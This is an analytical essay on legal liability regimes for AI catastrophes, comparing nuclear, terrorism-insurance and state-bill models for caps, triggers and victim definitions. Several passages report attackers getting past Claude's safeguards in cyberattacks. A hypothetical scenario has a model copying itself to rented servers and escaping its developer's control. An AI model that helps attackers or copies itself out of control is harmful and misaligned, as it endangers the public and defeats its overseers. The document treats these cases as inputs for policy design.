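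This resembles channeling in that it gives victims a large company to sue and spares them from tracing every contributor. But the bill exempts deployers, end users and small developers only from its own rules, so victims can still sue them for negligence, and the original developer may be able to recover from them under other laws. Legislators designing a capped regime with true channeling would have to decide whether to bar those claims. Letting the developer recover from anyone who deliberately removed safeguards would still deter such removal without delaying victims' compensation.

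### Where the evidence comes from

A developer that hosts its own model can record what users asked and what the model did. Those records are the best evidence available, but they belong to the likely defendant and cover only the part of an attack that involved that company.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in an operation against about 30 organizations. Anthropic's analysts based the estimate on the volume, speed and pattern of the requests, which came faster than people could have made them, but acknowledged that they could see only Claude's use. The figure measures Claude's share of the work, not whether Claude caused the attack. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the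 next step. That approval might have been necessary for the attack to continue and might have counted as "meaningful human intervention" under SB 3444.

Investigators can sometimes find evidence on an attacker's own computer. *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (Biasini, 2026) reports that researchers at Talos, Cisco's security group, collected records of prompts from attackers' computers. Those attackers were using hosted products, but similar records could reveal the use of open weights if a criminal had kept them. Without such records there may be almost no evidence, because a developer that publishes weights receives no report of what people do with them, and code in the style of a language model seldom shows which model wrote it.

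*AI Hacking Incidents* rates AI use as confirmed in 146 of its 289 cases, on grounds such as a provider's records or recovered prompts. In another 110, a credible investigator inferred AI use from what the attackers left behind, and in the remaining 33 it is only suspected. No model is named in 170 of the 289 cases. A court could obtain details that public reports often omit, but many victims would probably still struggle to identify a developer to sue.

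A legislature could require developers to keep their hosted models' records for a fixed period. If a developer had destroyed them, courts could presume that its model contributed. Without such a rule, developers would have a reason to keep as little as possible. The rule would considerably reduce privacy, since a company would have to store millions of innocent people's conversations for years in case one user turned out to be a criminal. Keeping only the conversations that safety systems had flagged would protect privacy better, but would leave no record of attacks that the systems had missed.

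### The breach of Mexican government agencies

An attack that began in December 2025 involved two hosted models, with much better evidence for one than for the other. Claims Journal (2026) reports that the Israeli security company Gambit Security, while looking for signs of active hacking, found publicly accessible material that included long conversations with Claude about breaking into Mexican government systems. Anthropic investigated, banned the accounts involved and confirmed that the hacker had eventually got past Claude's safeguards.

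That is strong evidence that Claude took part. Gambit had a commercial interest in a dramatic story, since it announced $61 million of funding on the same day, but Anthropic had strong reason to deny the finding and did not. In a later technical report, described in Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*, Gambit attributed about 75 percent of the remote hacking activity to Claude. Like Anthropic's estimate for the earlier campaign, that figure is a share of the activity and does not establish what the hackers could have done without the model.

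The evidence about ChatGPT conflicts. OpenAI said that it found attempts to break its rules and that its tools refused to comply. The later report said that the attackers used an OpenAI model to analyze stolen data and produced 2,597 reports from it. Both could be true if the model refused some requests and treated others as ordinary document analysis. A court would need OpenAI's records to find out whether that happened.

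Even good evidence about a model does not prove what the victims lost. Mexico's electoral institute said it had identified no recent breach, and the state of Jalisco denied that hackers had entered its systems. A claimant would have to connect the conversations to damage on a particular government computer, using records that the agency might not have kept.

### Cancer claims after Three Mile Island

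Nuclear law is a less useful precedent here than its admirers suggest. The Substack writer aashishreddy argues that Price-Anderson worked because the causal chain from a reactor failure to the harm is clear. An AI model's contribution to a biological attack might pass through several people, so the essay recommends transparency rules and legal presumptions to help victims prove it. The recommendation is sensible, but causation was also hard to trace for the people who blamed Three Mile Island for their tumors.

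More than 2,000 residents brought such claims. According to the Third Circuit's *In re TMI Litigation* (1999), they had to prove that the plant had released radiation above federal limits, that they had been exposed to it, that they were injured, and that the radiation caused their injuries. The residents knew which reactor had failed but could not show how much radiation had reached them.

The trial judge, Sylvia Rambo, thought most of the plaintiffs' expert witnesses were well qualified, but she found many of their methods unreliable and excluded most of the evidence about doses. Ten plaintiffs chosen as test cases lost without a trial, and Rambo then applied the result to everyone else. The appeals court upheld the judgment against the ten but reversed it for the others, who had not clearly agreed to rely on the same evidence. In December 2002, more than 23 years after the accident, Nygaard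 (2002), in *In re TMI Cases Consolidated II*, upheld a new judgment against the others because the evidence they had gathered had the same weaknesses.

The cancer claims over the fuel plant in Apollo failed in the same court. The court rejected the opinion of the plaintiffs' expert as a radiation version of the "any breath" theory, according to Marshall Dennehey's *Expert unable to opine on causation or class-wide damages*. That theory, from asbestos cases, treats every exposure, however small, as a substantial cause of the disease. McKee (2017), in *McMunn v. Babcock & Wilcox Power Generation Group, Inc*, agreed with the result but called the law "simply inadequate" for claims about exposure to excess radiation.

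A company whose accounts are emptied in an AI-assisted cyberattack usually knows roughly how it lost the money, but may not know whether a model made the theft possible. A cancer patient near a reactor, by contrast, knows the possible source of the illness but cannot prove that it was the cause. Someone who fell ill after an attack with a toxin designed with a model's help could have to prove both that the toxin caused the illness and that the model materially helped to make it.

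## Who declares that an incident has happened

Showing that a model contributed to a disaster can take years. Until someone settles the question, victims don't know whether they can claim on a special fund, and the developer doesn't know whether its liability has a limit. A statute could let a court or an official decide whether an incident has happened. It could also rely on an automatic measurement, or on total losses across the industry.

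Suppose that on May 4 a model copies itself from its developer's test servers to rented ones. Over the next two days an intruder gets into the control systems of several power companies, and blackouts in three states cost businesses $6 billion. The developer blames criminals with a stolen password and says the copied model did nothing.

| Who or what decides | Time needed | Likeliest error | Political pressure | Review |
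|---|---|---|---|---|
| A court | Years | Different courts reach different answers | Low | Appeal |
| An official | Weeks, or never | The official decides on early, incomplete evidence | High | None under American terrorism and nuclear law |
| A measurement | Hours or days | The trigger doesn't match the harm | Low on the day, high when Congress chooses the number | Only of whether the reading was correct |
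| An industry loss total | Months | Insurers disagree about which losses AI caused | Moderate | Usually a contract dispute |

A court is the most thorough of the four. It can order the developer to hand over its records and hear experts from both sides, and a higher court can correct its mistakes. But courts can be slow. Larry Silverstein and his insurers were still in court five years after the attacks on the World Trade Center. If businesses sued over the blackouts in all three states, one jury might blame the model and another the criminals. The cap would then apply to some claims but not others, unless the statute sent every case to the same court.

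### Certifying an act of terrorism

For terrorism insurance, Congress had the Treasury secretary decide whether an incident qualifies. After September 11, 2001, insurers largely stopped covering terrorism, and the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 (TRIA) required them to offer terrorism coverage to businesses again in return for federal help with very large losses. Under U.S. Treasury's *Title I of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*, a consolidated text of the law, that help is available only if the Treasury secretary certifies an "act of terrorism" after consulting the attorney general and the secretary of homeland security. The act must be violent or dangerous, must generally cause damage in the United States, and must be part of an effort to coerce the public or to influence the government by coercion. The Treasury secretary must make the decision personally, and no court may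 review it.

The Treasury secretary cannot certify an act of terrorism unless it causes more than $5 million in insured losses. Insurers then receive federal money only if certified acts cause more than $200 million in insured losses in the same year. Two certified attacks that each caused $120 million in insured losses that year would together pass the second threshold. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026), no secretary has ever certified an attack, although insurers collected an estimated $68.3 billion in terrorism premiums from 2003 through 2023.

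Certification also changes where victims can sue. It replaces state-law claims for injury and property damage with a single federal claim, and a panel of judges picks the court or courts that will hear it. The panel must choose within 90 days of the attack, but the secretary has no deadline for certifying. A late certification could therefore move cases out of state courts after months of litigation.

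The federal terrorism insurance program expires at the end of 2027. The House passed a seven-year extension on June 29, 2026, and the Senate passed a different version by unanimous consent on September 28, as Hemenway (2026) reports in *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*. Only the House version would change how certification works. Congress still has to reconcile the two, according to *Reauthorizing Federal Terrorism Insurance* by the Real Estate Roundtable, a property industry group that lobbies for the program. Newsroom America listed a House vote on terrorism insurance for the week of December 7.

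TRIA would be little help with the blackouts. If the model acted alone, no "individual or individuals" committed the act, and if the criminals wanted money, they weren't trying to coerce a government. Even for politically motivated attacks, an article from the Casualty Actuarial Society raises the question of whether a program designed for physical terrorism can realistically work for a catastrophic cyberattack.

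### Why nobody certified the Boston bombing

The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 killed three people and injured hundreds. Treasury did not certify it because insured losses stayed below $5 million, according to Insurance Journal's *A Look Back at Boston Marathon Bombing Insurance Claims* (2023). Risk & Insurance's *Boston Bombing* reports that the state insurance regulator put insured losses at about $2.5 million.

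TRIA counts only certain kinds of commercial insurance and leaves out health and life insurance, so it misses much of the harm to people. A bomb that destroyed an empty, insured warehouse worth $6 million could have passed the threshold. For AI, a threshold based on insured losses would be even less reliable, because insurers are now excluding AI from ordinary policies. The $6 billion of blackout losses might lead to only a few hundred million dollars in insurance claims.

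Because of the uncertainty, businesses near the finish line that had terrorism insurance couldn't collect under it, according to a risk managers' association quoted in Insurance Journal's *Boston Bombing Lesson* (2015). Their policies typically required certification. Businesses without terrorism insurance worried that the attack would be certified, which would have let insurers refuse to pay under standard policies that exclude terrorism. Those with terrorism insurance may not have lost much, since an ordinary policy would normally still cover an uncertified attack. One lawyer told Risk & Insurance that the lack of certification was "a win for policyholders", especially small businesses.

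Treasury reviewed the bombing without telling anyone outside the department. In September 2014, seventeen months after the attack, a spokesperson said only that the secretary "has not determined" that there had been an act of terrorism. *Terrorism Risk Insurance* (2020), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, found that most of the insurers GAO interviewed feared a similar silence after the next attack. Insurers that delayed claims while waiting for an answer could break state law. The report also found that the Department of Homeland Security and Treasury disagreed about Homeland Security's role in the consultation.

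The U.S. Treasury rejected a deadline for certification in *The Process for Certifying an "Act of Terrorism"* (2015), although seven of the nine commenters had favored one, with most suggesting between 30 and 90 days. Treasury replied that investigators might need longer to establish a motive, and that insurers might not know their losses yet. One commenter had noted that workers' compensation losses take at least six months to estimate with much confidence. Certification is also final, so the secretary could not correct a hurried decision when better evidence arrived. These are good reasons to allow extensions, but not to leave the public without information, and Treasury accepted that public updates would help.

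The House bill, the *TRIA Program Reauthorization Act of 2026*, would require the secretary to announce a review within 30 days of starting it and decide within 90 days of the announcement. The secretary could extend the review, but could not certify an act more than a year after the damage. The bill would also raise the minimum loss to $10 million for acts in 2029 or later.

This would have given businesses in Boston an answer, but only if Treasury had admitted that it was conducting a review. A secretary could avoid the question by never beginning one. An AI statute could prevent this by letting anyone with a substantial claim demand a decision, and by starting the time limit on the day of the demand.

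### MGM and the victims of the Las Vegas shooting

The SAFETY Act, also from 2002, is closer to a cap on AI liability because it limits what a company owes to victims. Congress wanted businesses to develop anti-terrorism products without fearing ruin if one failed. The Department of Homeland Security approves a product or service in advance and sets the amount of liability insurance its seller must carry. If the department later declares an attack an act of terrorism, the seller's liability for the attack cannot exceed that amount. A company required to carry $50 million of insurance would owe at most $50 million, even if its faulty scanner let through a bomb that killed 300 people. By 2018 the department had approved more than a thousand technologies, according to The Nevada Independent.

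On October 1, 2017, a gunman fired from the Mandalay Bay hotel in Las Vegas into the crowd at a country music festival and killed 58 people. MGM Resorts owned both the hotel and the concert venue. In July 2018 it sued more than 800 victims in California and more than 200 in Nevada, according to MPR News' *MGM files lawsuits denying liability over Las Vegas shooting* (2018). It asked federal judges to declare that it owed the victims nothing, and it sought no money from them.

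MGM had no SAFETY Act approval for its own security. *MGM Asserts the Las Vegas Shooting Was an Act of Terrorism* (Pashkoff, 2018) outlines MGM's argument, which relied on the approval held by Contemporary Services Corporation, the security company at the concert. According to Snopes, MGM maintained that the Act made the security company the liable party. Brian Finch, a lawyer, told ABA Journal's *MGM Resorts uses an obscure law* that this was the first test of the Act. He thought MGM was stretching the Act much too far.

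The other obstacle was that Homeland Security had not declared the shooting an act of terrorism. The SAFETY Act's definition is looser than TRIA's and doesn't require a political motive, so the department could perhaps have done so even though investigators never found a clear one. MGM eventually settled with virtually all of the more than 4,400 claimants, according to *MGM Resorts Negotiates Settlement of Mass Shooting Litigation*, a note by MGM's lawyers at Munger, Tolles & Olson. The settlement left the central questions about the Act unresolved.

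Businesses that use AI could also lobby officials to declare an incident. Suppose a hospital ignores repeated warnings about a scheduling agent, and 200 patients are harmed when urgent appointments disappear. If an official declares an AI incident, channeling makes the developer liable for every claim and the hospital pays nothing. The hospital would therefore press for a declaration, while patients with good evidence of its carelessness would oppose one. Neither side's reasons would have much to do with whether the agent caused the harm. A statute could reduce the lobbying by keeping businesses liable for their own recklessness after a declaration.

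### A finding that no court can review

Under the U.S. Code, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) decision that an event was or was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence (ENO) is also "final and conclusive." But the NRC has to use written criteria, so outsiders could compare the doses at Three Mile Island with published limits, even though they couldn't appeal the decision. The Treasury secretary has to judge what attackers were trying to achieve, which is much harder for outsiders to check.

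The NRC's finding also has less effect on the amount owed, because the nuclear cap applies with or without it. If an official's unreviewable declaration brought an AI cap into force, that official could cut a company's liability from $60 billion to $15 billion. The company would spend heavily to influence the decision, and the administration might worry about losing a leading AI developer.

The usual argument against review is delay, since victims gain little from a quick declaration if appeals suspend it for four years. As a compromise, a single appeals court could have perhaps 60 days to check whether the official followed the written criteria, while emergency payments continued. The court wouldn't have to decide again what the model did, but it could reject a declaration made without evidence.

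### Catastrophe bonds and automatic triggers

Catastrophe bonds already use automatic triggers for natural disasters. Investors put money into a separate fund and earn a high return as long as no disaster occurs. If one does, they forfeit some or all of the money, which goes toward the losses. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (January 2026) proposes that frontier developers issue similar bonds and compares three kinds of trigger.

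One possible trigger is a court's award of damages, which is accurate but slow. Another is a measured event, known as a parametric trigger. For an earthquake, this might be a magnitude of 7.0 within 50 miles of a city. The article's example for AI is a model autonomously gaining access to resources above a set amount. It is hard to choose a measurement that reliably indicates a catastrophe. A trigger based on self-copying would have gone off on May 4, before the blackouts began, and even if the criminals had caused the blackouts. It would also have missed a model that shut down the power grid without copying itself.

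Government seismologists measure the earthquakes that trigger a catastrophe bond, using instruments that neither the bond's issuer nor its investors control. The systems that would detect an AI model copying itself are usually controlled by its developer. If the developer had issued a bond that paid out after such an event, it would have a financial reason to report the event, because the investors' money would help pay its liabilities, but if a statute imposed strict liability after the same event, the developer would have a reason not to report it. A statute that used this trigger would therefore need someone other than the developer to detect the event.

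The third trigger is an index, which pays out when AI-related losses across the whole industry pass a certain level. TRIA's $200 million threshold works similarly, though it counts only losses from acts that the secretary has already certified. An index avoids arguments about which company's model caused a loss and how many incidents there were, but somebody still has to decide which losses involved AI. AI Frontiers acknowledges that an index could also weaken each developer's incentive to be careful by spreading the cost of its failures. Under a liability statute, a year of unrelated chatbot errors could bring total losses close to the trigger level, so that a fairly small accident would then trigger the special rules for everybody.

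The article suggests combining the first two triggers. A measured technical failure would move the money into escrow, where neither the developer nor the investors could touch it, and victims would be paid after a court confirmed liability. In the blackout case, the money would be in escrow within days and might stay there until 2031. This protects victims from a developer that spends its cash or goes bankrupt during the lawsuit, but it doesn't pay them any sooner. A false alarm could also lock up investors' money for years without any catastrophe having happened, and they would want a higher return for taking that risk.

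The article already estimates that return to be high. It assumes investors would expect to lose 2 percent of their money in an average year and would want annual payments of 10 to 14 percent. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds would raise between about $350 million and $500 million. Even $500 million would cover only about 8 percent of the blackout losses, so the proposal's triggers are more useful here than the money it would raise.

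An AI statute could adapt the escrow arrangement by using a technical trigger to freeze assets and start small emergency payments, while leaving the cap for a court to apply later. A mistaken reading would then inconvenience the developer and cost it some money, but it wouldn't take away anyone's right to sue for their full loss.

### When the rest of the industry starts to pay

Some proposals need a second decision about when other companies must contribute. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes making all frontier developers cover any damages from a catastrophe beyond what the responsible company could pay. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was, judged by figures such as computing power and AI revenue. Friedman hopes this would give developers a reason to watch one another.

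The simplest rule is exhaustion, under which the other companies pay nothing until the responsible company has run out of money. State funds that protect the customers of failed insurers work this way. Friedman's alternatives set the trigger at a fixed sum, at a percentage of the most the company could pay, or by the decision of a designated authority. The table applies these rules to a $100 billion judgment, using an illustrative fixed sum of $20 billion and a percentage threshold of 50%.

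| Rule | Company able to pay $60 billion | Company able to pay $5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustion | It pays $60 billion and the others pay $40 billion | It pays $5 billion and the others pay $95 billion |
| Fixed sum | It pays $20 billion and the others pay $80 billion | It pays $5 billion, the others pay $80 billion and victims lose $15 billion |
| Percentage of capacity | It pays $30 billion and the others pay $70 billion | It pays $2.5 billion and the others pay $97.5 billion |
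| Authority's decision | The authority decides | The authority decides |

A fixed sum is the easiest trigger to apply, since a court only has to read the judgment. But a small company could run out of money before reaching the sum, so the rule would need running out of money as an alternative trigger. The percentage rule requires a valuation of the company, which could depend on the date. A developer worth $300 billion on the morning of an accident might be worth a tenth of that a week later.

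Exhaustion gives the responsible company the most reason to be careful, but Friedman worries that it could destroy a developer on the verge of a major safety breakthrough, or let a less scrupulous buyer acquire the developer's staff and technology. If an authority could make an exception for such a company, every developer in trouble would claim to be close to a breakthrough, and officials would have little way of telling which claims were true. All four rules take effect only after someone has found the first company liable, as Friedman recognizes, so they can't replace a decision that an incident has happened.

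### Which agency could decide for AI

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, is an obvious candidate to declare an incident. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed making it the government's main evaluator of those models. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security and Technology commentary on the proposal, Khan (2026) doubts that CAISI could do that job yet. For instance, there is no agreed method for measuring loss of control. Under the proposal, CAISI would develop its methods with the companies it evaluates, using measurements they supply. Khan warns that a neutral law built on such benchmarks would be "in effect, an industry regime".

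CAISI would have another conflict if it also declared incidents. It would have to announce that a model it had tested before release had caused a catastrophe, perhaps in a way its tests had missed. The Treasury has less of a stake in the tests and some experience with insurance losses, but no particular expertise in AI. A small independent board could decide instead, with CAISI explaining what the model did and the Treasury estimating the losses. The board's members would need fixed terms so that a president couldn't replace them during an investigation, though the courts might not uphold that protection.

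Congress shouldn't leave the whole definition to the body that decides whether an incident has happened. OpenAI's proposal would require companies to report a "critical safety incident", and Khan expects years of argument over what that means. The precedent is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. The comparison is a little pessimistic about reporting, because a California law already in force defines the same phrase. But a similar delay would be more serious for liability. A late reporting rule means that the government receives fewer reports, whereas if a catastrophe happened before an agency had finished defining the term, nobody would know whether the cap applied. Congress could prevent that by writing default criteria into the statute that would apply until the agency replaced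 them.

The decision-maker would also need access to the developer's logs. Treasury's 2015 study recommended telling insurers before any attack what loss data they would have to supply and in what format. An AI statute could do the same for developers and let investigators copy the relevant records within 48 hours of a suspected incident. If a developer refused access or destroyed records, the decision-maker could presume that the model contributed to the incident, but this presumption should apply only against the developer. Otherwise a company facing claims far above the cap could withhold its logs, get the incident declared and pay less.

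None of this would work for a model whose weights anyone can download, because its developer would have no logs to hand over. The board could still use an index of losses to detect a costly incident, but not to identify which model caused it.

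## Which victims each definition includes or leaves out

The wording of the definition determines who can claim, even when everyone agrees on what a model did. The comparison below is invented, including its amounts. Suppose Congress makes frontier developers strictly liable for AI incidents, caps the liability at $10 billion per incident, and requires enough insurance and industry money to cover it. People whose losses fit the definition claim on this money and give up their ordinary lawsuits, while everyone else has to sue under ordinary law.

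Congress could choose among four definitions for the trigger. A nuclear-style definition would set no minimum loss and would keep the U.S. Code's list of harms, from bodily injury to loss of use of property, but the harm would have to result from a frontier model's outputs or actions instead of from nuclear material. The other three definitions come from Illinois's SB 3444, California's SB 53 and the Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act. SB 53's definition needs a small adjustment, because "catastrophic risk" refers to harm that might occur. To cover harm that has occurred, Congress could use a phrase from the Counsel Stack text, "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".

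Four events test the definitions:

- Grid attack: an AI agent that nobody is directing damages a power network in one night. Sixty people die, and property claims reach $14 billion.
- Hospital deaths: a faulty medical model contributes to 180 deaths, spread evenly over 14 months and many hospitals. Doctors review its advice before acting on it.
- Bioweapon attack: a person uses an open-weight model and other sources to make a biological weapon that kills 900 people.
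- Emergency withdrawal: a developer shuts off a model that it no longer trusts. Customers lose $3 billion, but nobody suffers an injury or any damage to property.

Each death gives rise to a claim of $5 million.

| Trigger | Grid attack | Hospital deaths | Bioweapon attack | Emergency withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-style | In | In | Disputed | Mostly out |
| SB 3444 | Property owners in, families disputed | Out | Disputed | Out |
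| SB 53 | In | Out | Disputed | Disputed if the model was escaping control, otherwise out |
| ARCH Act | In | In, unless the model has only one task | Disputed | Disputed |

### The grid attack

All four definitions include the property owners. Their claims total $14 billion and the cap is $10 billion, so each would receive about 71 cents per dollar of loss. Adding the 60 families' $300 million in claims would lower everyone's share to about 70 cents.

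The nuclear-style definition is the simplest to apply because it requires no counting. Under it, a grocer whose freezer burned out qualifies on the same terms as a steel mill.

SB 3444 requires 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of "damages to rights in property". The property losses are well above that threshold, and the agent's conduct qualifies under the bill's second route if a person who did the same thing would have committed a crime. But the 60 deaths fall short of 100. Read literally, the bill would let the steel mill claim on the fund and exclude the family of a patient whose ventilator stopped. If another 40 people had serious injuries, the total would reach 100 and the family would qualify too.

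SB 53's threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property loss, and the attack meets both parts. The law also lists cyberattacks by name, so a court would not have to imagine a human committing the crime. Its weakness as a trigger is that it covers only a "foreseeable and material risk". A developer could argue that nobody had foreseen an attack of this kind, and a court would have to decide what the developer should have expected. Courts consider much the same question in negligence cases, and strict liability is supposed to avoid it. The argument would probably fail for an attack on a power grid, which people have worried about for years, but it might succeed for a more unusual accident.

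The Future of Life Institute's bill covers property damage above $1 billion and significant disruption of critical infrastructure, with no minimum for the disruption. Its wording doesn't quite fit the families' case, because it defines catastrophic harm as harm "that results in" such a disruption, while these deaths resulted from one. A court would probably include the families anyway, because the bill is meant to ensure a remedy for people who suffer this kind of harm.

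### The hospital deaths

Three times as many people die in the hospitals as in the grid attack, but two of the four definitions leave them out.

SB 3444 has no time limit and no single-event rule, so the developer or the families could add up all 180 deaths and pass the threshold of 100. The deaths still don't qualify, because the case involves no weapon and doctors reviewed the model's advice. Even if a court found the doctors' review too hasty to be meaningful, the families would need to show that a person giving the same advice would have committed a crime.

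SB 53 excludes the deaths for a similar reason. Bad medical advice is not an autonomous crime, an escape from control or help with a weapon, so the deaths would be left out even if lawyers could show that they came from a "single incident".

The ARCH Act sets a threshold of 100 deaths over any twelve months. Spread evenly over 14 months, the model's 180 deaths come to about 12.9 a month, or about 154 in any twelve of those months. The total passes 100 during the eighth month. Each of the 180 deaths falls within at least one qualifying twelve-month period, so the definition leaves out none of the families.

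The bill also has an exception that could decide the case. A model designed and deployed exclusively for a single, well-defined task in a constrained environment "is not a high-capability AI model". A model that only reads chest scans might fit that description, but a general model adapted for hospitals would not. The exception is badly drafted, because the bill's main rule of strict liability applies to a "frontier AI model" and the bill never defines "high-capability". The drafters presumably meant the two terms to have the same meaning.

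Under the nuclear-style definition, each death qualifies on its own, and courts have accepted that an "occurrence" can last for years. The claims total $900 million, far below the cap, so nobody would need to decide whether the deaths were one incident or 180.

### The biological weapon

Nine hundred deaths exceed every threshold, and the Illinois and California lists both include biological weapons. The dispute is over how much the model contributed, since the attacker also used other sources.

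The nuclear-style wording favors the families most. It requires only that the deaths arise out of or result from the model's outputs, and it has no exception for crimes by outsiders. SB 3444 requires the model to have "caused or materially enabled" the deaths, so the developer would argue that the attacker could have carried out the attack without it.

The families would have a harder case under SB 53. Publishing the weights counts as deployment, because the law defines "deploy" to include making a model available for modification or copying. But the model must have given "expert-level assistance", and the law excludes information that was publicly available outside foundation models. The developer could show that the attacker's other sources already contained what the model supplied. The families would have to answer that the model put scattered facts together or corrected the attacker's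 mistakes, and they might have no record of the conversations to prove it.

Under the ARCH Act's provision on open weights, the deaths must be reasonably foreseeable and occur within five years of the release. Foreseeability would be easy to prove if the developer's own tests had shown a risk involving biological weapons. A developer that had never run such tests could more easily deny foreseeability, which gives developers a reason not to test, although a court could ask what a reasonable developer would have found.

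If the families do qualify, their claims come to $4.5 billion and the fund can pay them in full.

### The emergency withdrawal

The customers who lose $3 billion when the model is withdrawn have the weakest claim to be victims of an AI incident, because the model's absence causes their losses. Similarly, factories that lose electricity when a reactor shuts down as a precaution are not victims of a nuclear incident.

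Under the nuclear-style definition, some customers' best argument is "loss of use of property". According to Gorsuch's account of the Rocky Flats case, Dow and Rockwell persuaded the court to require physical damage or the loss of a specific, particularized use. A warehouse whose robots stopped for four days has lost a specific use of its robots, but an advertising agency whose staff had to write their own copy has lost time and money, not the use of any property. Both would still have to show that the loss resulted from the model's outputs or actions. A clause like the one on precautionary evacuations would not help either business, because a public official has to order the evacuation and here the developer acted alone.

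SB 3444 excludes the customers because there was no weapon or criminal conduct. SB 53 might include them if the developer withdrew the model because it was escaping control, which is a listed hazard. California's definition of property includes intangible property, so the customers could argue that they had lost more than $1 billion in contractual rights. That argument seems a stretch, and a court might well find that they had lost a service rather than property.

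The ARCH Act comes closest to including them. Besides infrastructure, it covers significant disruption of "any model or asset" if the disruption would have a debilitating impact on the state's security, economic stability, public health or safety. Shutting off a model that much of a state's economy depends on could qualify. But the bill requires harm "caused by an AI model", and the developer would argue that its own decision caused the losses. If the developer lost that argument, a customer whose contract allowed it to recover only a year's fees could claim its whole loss, because the bill also overrides contract terms that limit the developer's liability.

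There is a strong reason to leave out customers who lose service when a developer withdraws a dangerous model. A developer that owed them $3 billion for switching the model off would have an incentive to leave it running until the danger was certain. Customers can also partly protect themselves by arranging a backup or negotiating a better contract, which strangers hurt by the model cannot do. If a legislature wants to compensate these customers, requiring insurance for service interruptions would be safer than treating the withdrawal as a catastrophe.

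### What inclusion is worth

Whether a victim is better off under the definition depends on how the law treats the people the definition includes. One example is a factory owner who loses $10 million in the grid attack. The table leaves out legal costs, delay and the families' claims.

| Situation | Average recovery from the developer |
|---|---|
| Inside the capped regime | $7.1 million |
| Outside, with a 40 percent chance of proving fault against a developer that can pay everyone | $4.0 million |
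| Outside, with a 90 percent chance of proving fault against the same developer | $9.0 million |
| Outside and certain to win, but the developer has only $4 billion for all claimants | $2.9 million |
| Covered by SB 3444's immunity, and the developer met its conditions | Nothing |

The owner does better outside the regime only if the chance of proving fault is above 71 percent, assuming the developer can pay everyone in full. If the developer has only $4 billion, even an owner who is sure to win would get much less than the capped payment.

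The U.S. Supreme Court relied heavily on this comparison in 1978, when it upheld the nuclear cap, then $560 million, against a challenge from people who lived near two plants that Duke Power was building in the Carolinas. An expert had testified that Duke, one of the country's largest utilities, could not raise more than about $200 million for damages before becoming insolvent. The Court also quoted the NRC's chairman, who had told Congress in 1975 that "it is collecting a judgment, not filing a lawsuit, that counts". Without a common fund, the first claimants to win would take what the company had and later ones would get nothing.

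The neighbors argued that the nuclear waiver of defenses was an "idle gesture", because state courts would probably hold a reactor owner strictly liable anyway. The Court replied that ordinary strict liability has exceptions for acts of God and the acts of third parties. That reply is even stronger for the bioweapon attack, because a third party planned all of it. The families in that case gain the most from being covered by a compensation regime, since the attacker is unlikely to have any money and whoever published the weights might not have much either.

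Developers also have reasons to want a case to fall within the definition. Gorsuch observed that defendants in nuclear cases often have as much incentive as plaintiffs to accept that a nuclear incident caused the harm, because they then receive financial protection. Dow and Rockwell instead argued that no nuclear incident had occurred, in order to overturn one judgment, and their neighbors then sued successfully under state law. Gorsuch added in a footnote that the companies could hardly have changed their position again, because courts normally stop a party from winning on one theory and then relying on an incompatible one. The same rule would discourage an AI developer from denying that an incident had occurred while claims were small, then asserting that one had occurred when claims approached the cap.

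The right to bring claims outside a liability cap is valuable to claimants and expensive for companies. Morgan Lewis' *Tenth Circuit Finds Price-Anderson Act Does Not Preempt Nuisance Claims* said the Rocky Flats ruling would significantly expand nuclear operators' potential liability if other courts followed it.

A law that adds a remedy without taking any away cannot hurt the claimants it includes. The ARCH Act is such a law, since it has no cap and expressly preserves claims for negligence, product liability and fraud. A family in the hospital case could sue the developer under strict liability and still sue the hospital if it was negligent. A fixed fund that did not restrict other lawsuits would be nearly as good for each claimant, although once the fund could not pay every claim in full, each new claimant would reduce the others' shares.

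Victims who would want the definition to cover them if it opened a fund would want to be left out if it conferred immunity. In the grid attack, a literal reading of SB 3444 favors the steel mill over the families if the definition opens a fund. If the definition confers immunity, as it does in the Illinois bill, the mill recovers nothing from a developer that met the conditions, while the families can still sue. The hospital patients, whom the definition leaves out, also keep their claims.

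Families of people killed with a biological weapon would find it especially difficult to win a lawsuit. In an ordinary suit, they would have to prove that the model helped cause the deaths. But to get immunity, the developer would also need proof that a frontier model caused or materially enabled deaths through a biological weapon. The families could try to show that the model contributed enough to make the developer liable but too little to have "materially enabled" the attack, but the range between those two thresholds is very narrow. Otherwise they would need to prove that the developer caused the deaths intentionally or recklessly. Anat Lior, the Drexel law professor, told Munis that intent would be very hard to prove in a case involving AI.

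The Illinois bill treated a developer as complying if it followed another state's "substantially similar" safety framework, so some developers already following California's SB 53 might have qualified for the immunity without doing anything new. California itself offers them no immunity. The Illinois bill would also have stopped applying once the federal government adopted overlapping requirements, but it didn't state whether developers would keep their immunity for harm that had already happened.

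### Losses that the definitions omit

A definition may list the losses that count toward a threshold without specifying which losses a victim can recover once it is met. Nuclear law mostly avoids this problem by using the same list of harms for both purposes. The AI definitions were not written for a capped fund, and they leave more unsettled about which losses victims could recover.

Purely financial loss is the largest omission. Suppose the grid attack also costs shops and offices $5 billion in sales without damaging their property. Under the nuclear-style wording, a business that could not open can probably claim for losing the use of its premises, so total claims rise to $19 billion and every victim receives about 53 cents per dollar claimed. If the law pays only for damaged property, its owners receive 71 cents per dollar and the businesses that lost only sales receive nothing. The developer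 pays $10 billion either way, so including those businesses would transfer about $2.6 billion to them from the other victims.

Courts in ordinary negligence cases usually refuse claims for financial loss alone, partly because such losses can spread without limit. A blackout that closes a factory also hurts its suppliers, their employees and the cafés where those employees eat lunch. Requiring claimants to have lost the use of their own property is a reasonable limit, since it includes the factory but excludes a café that kept its electricity and lost customers.

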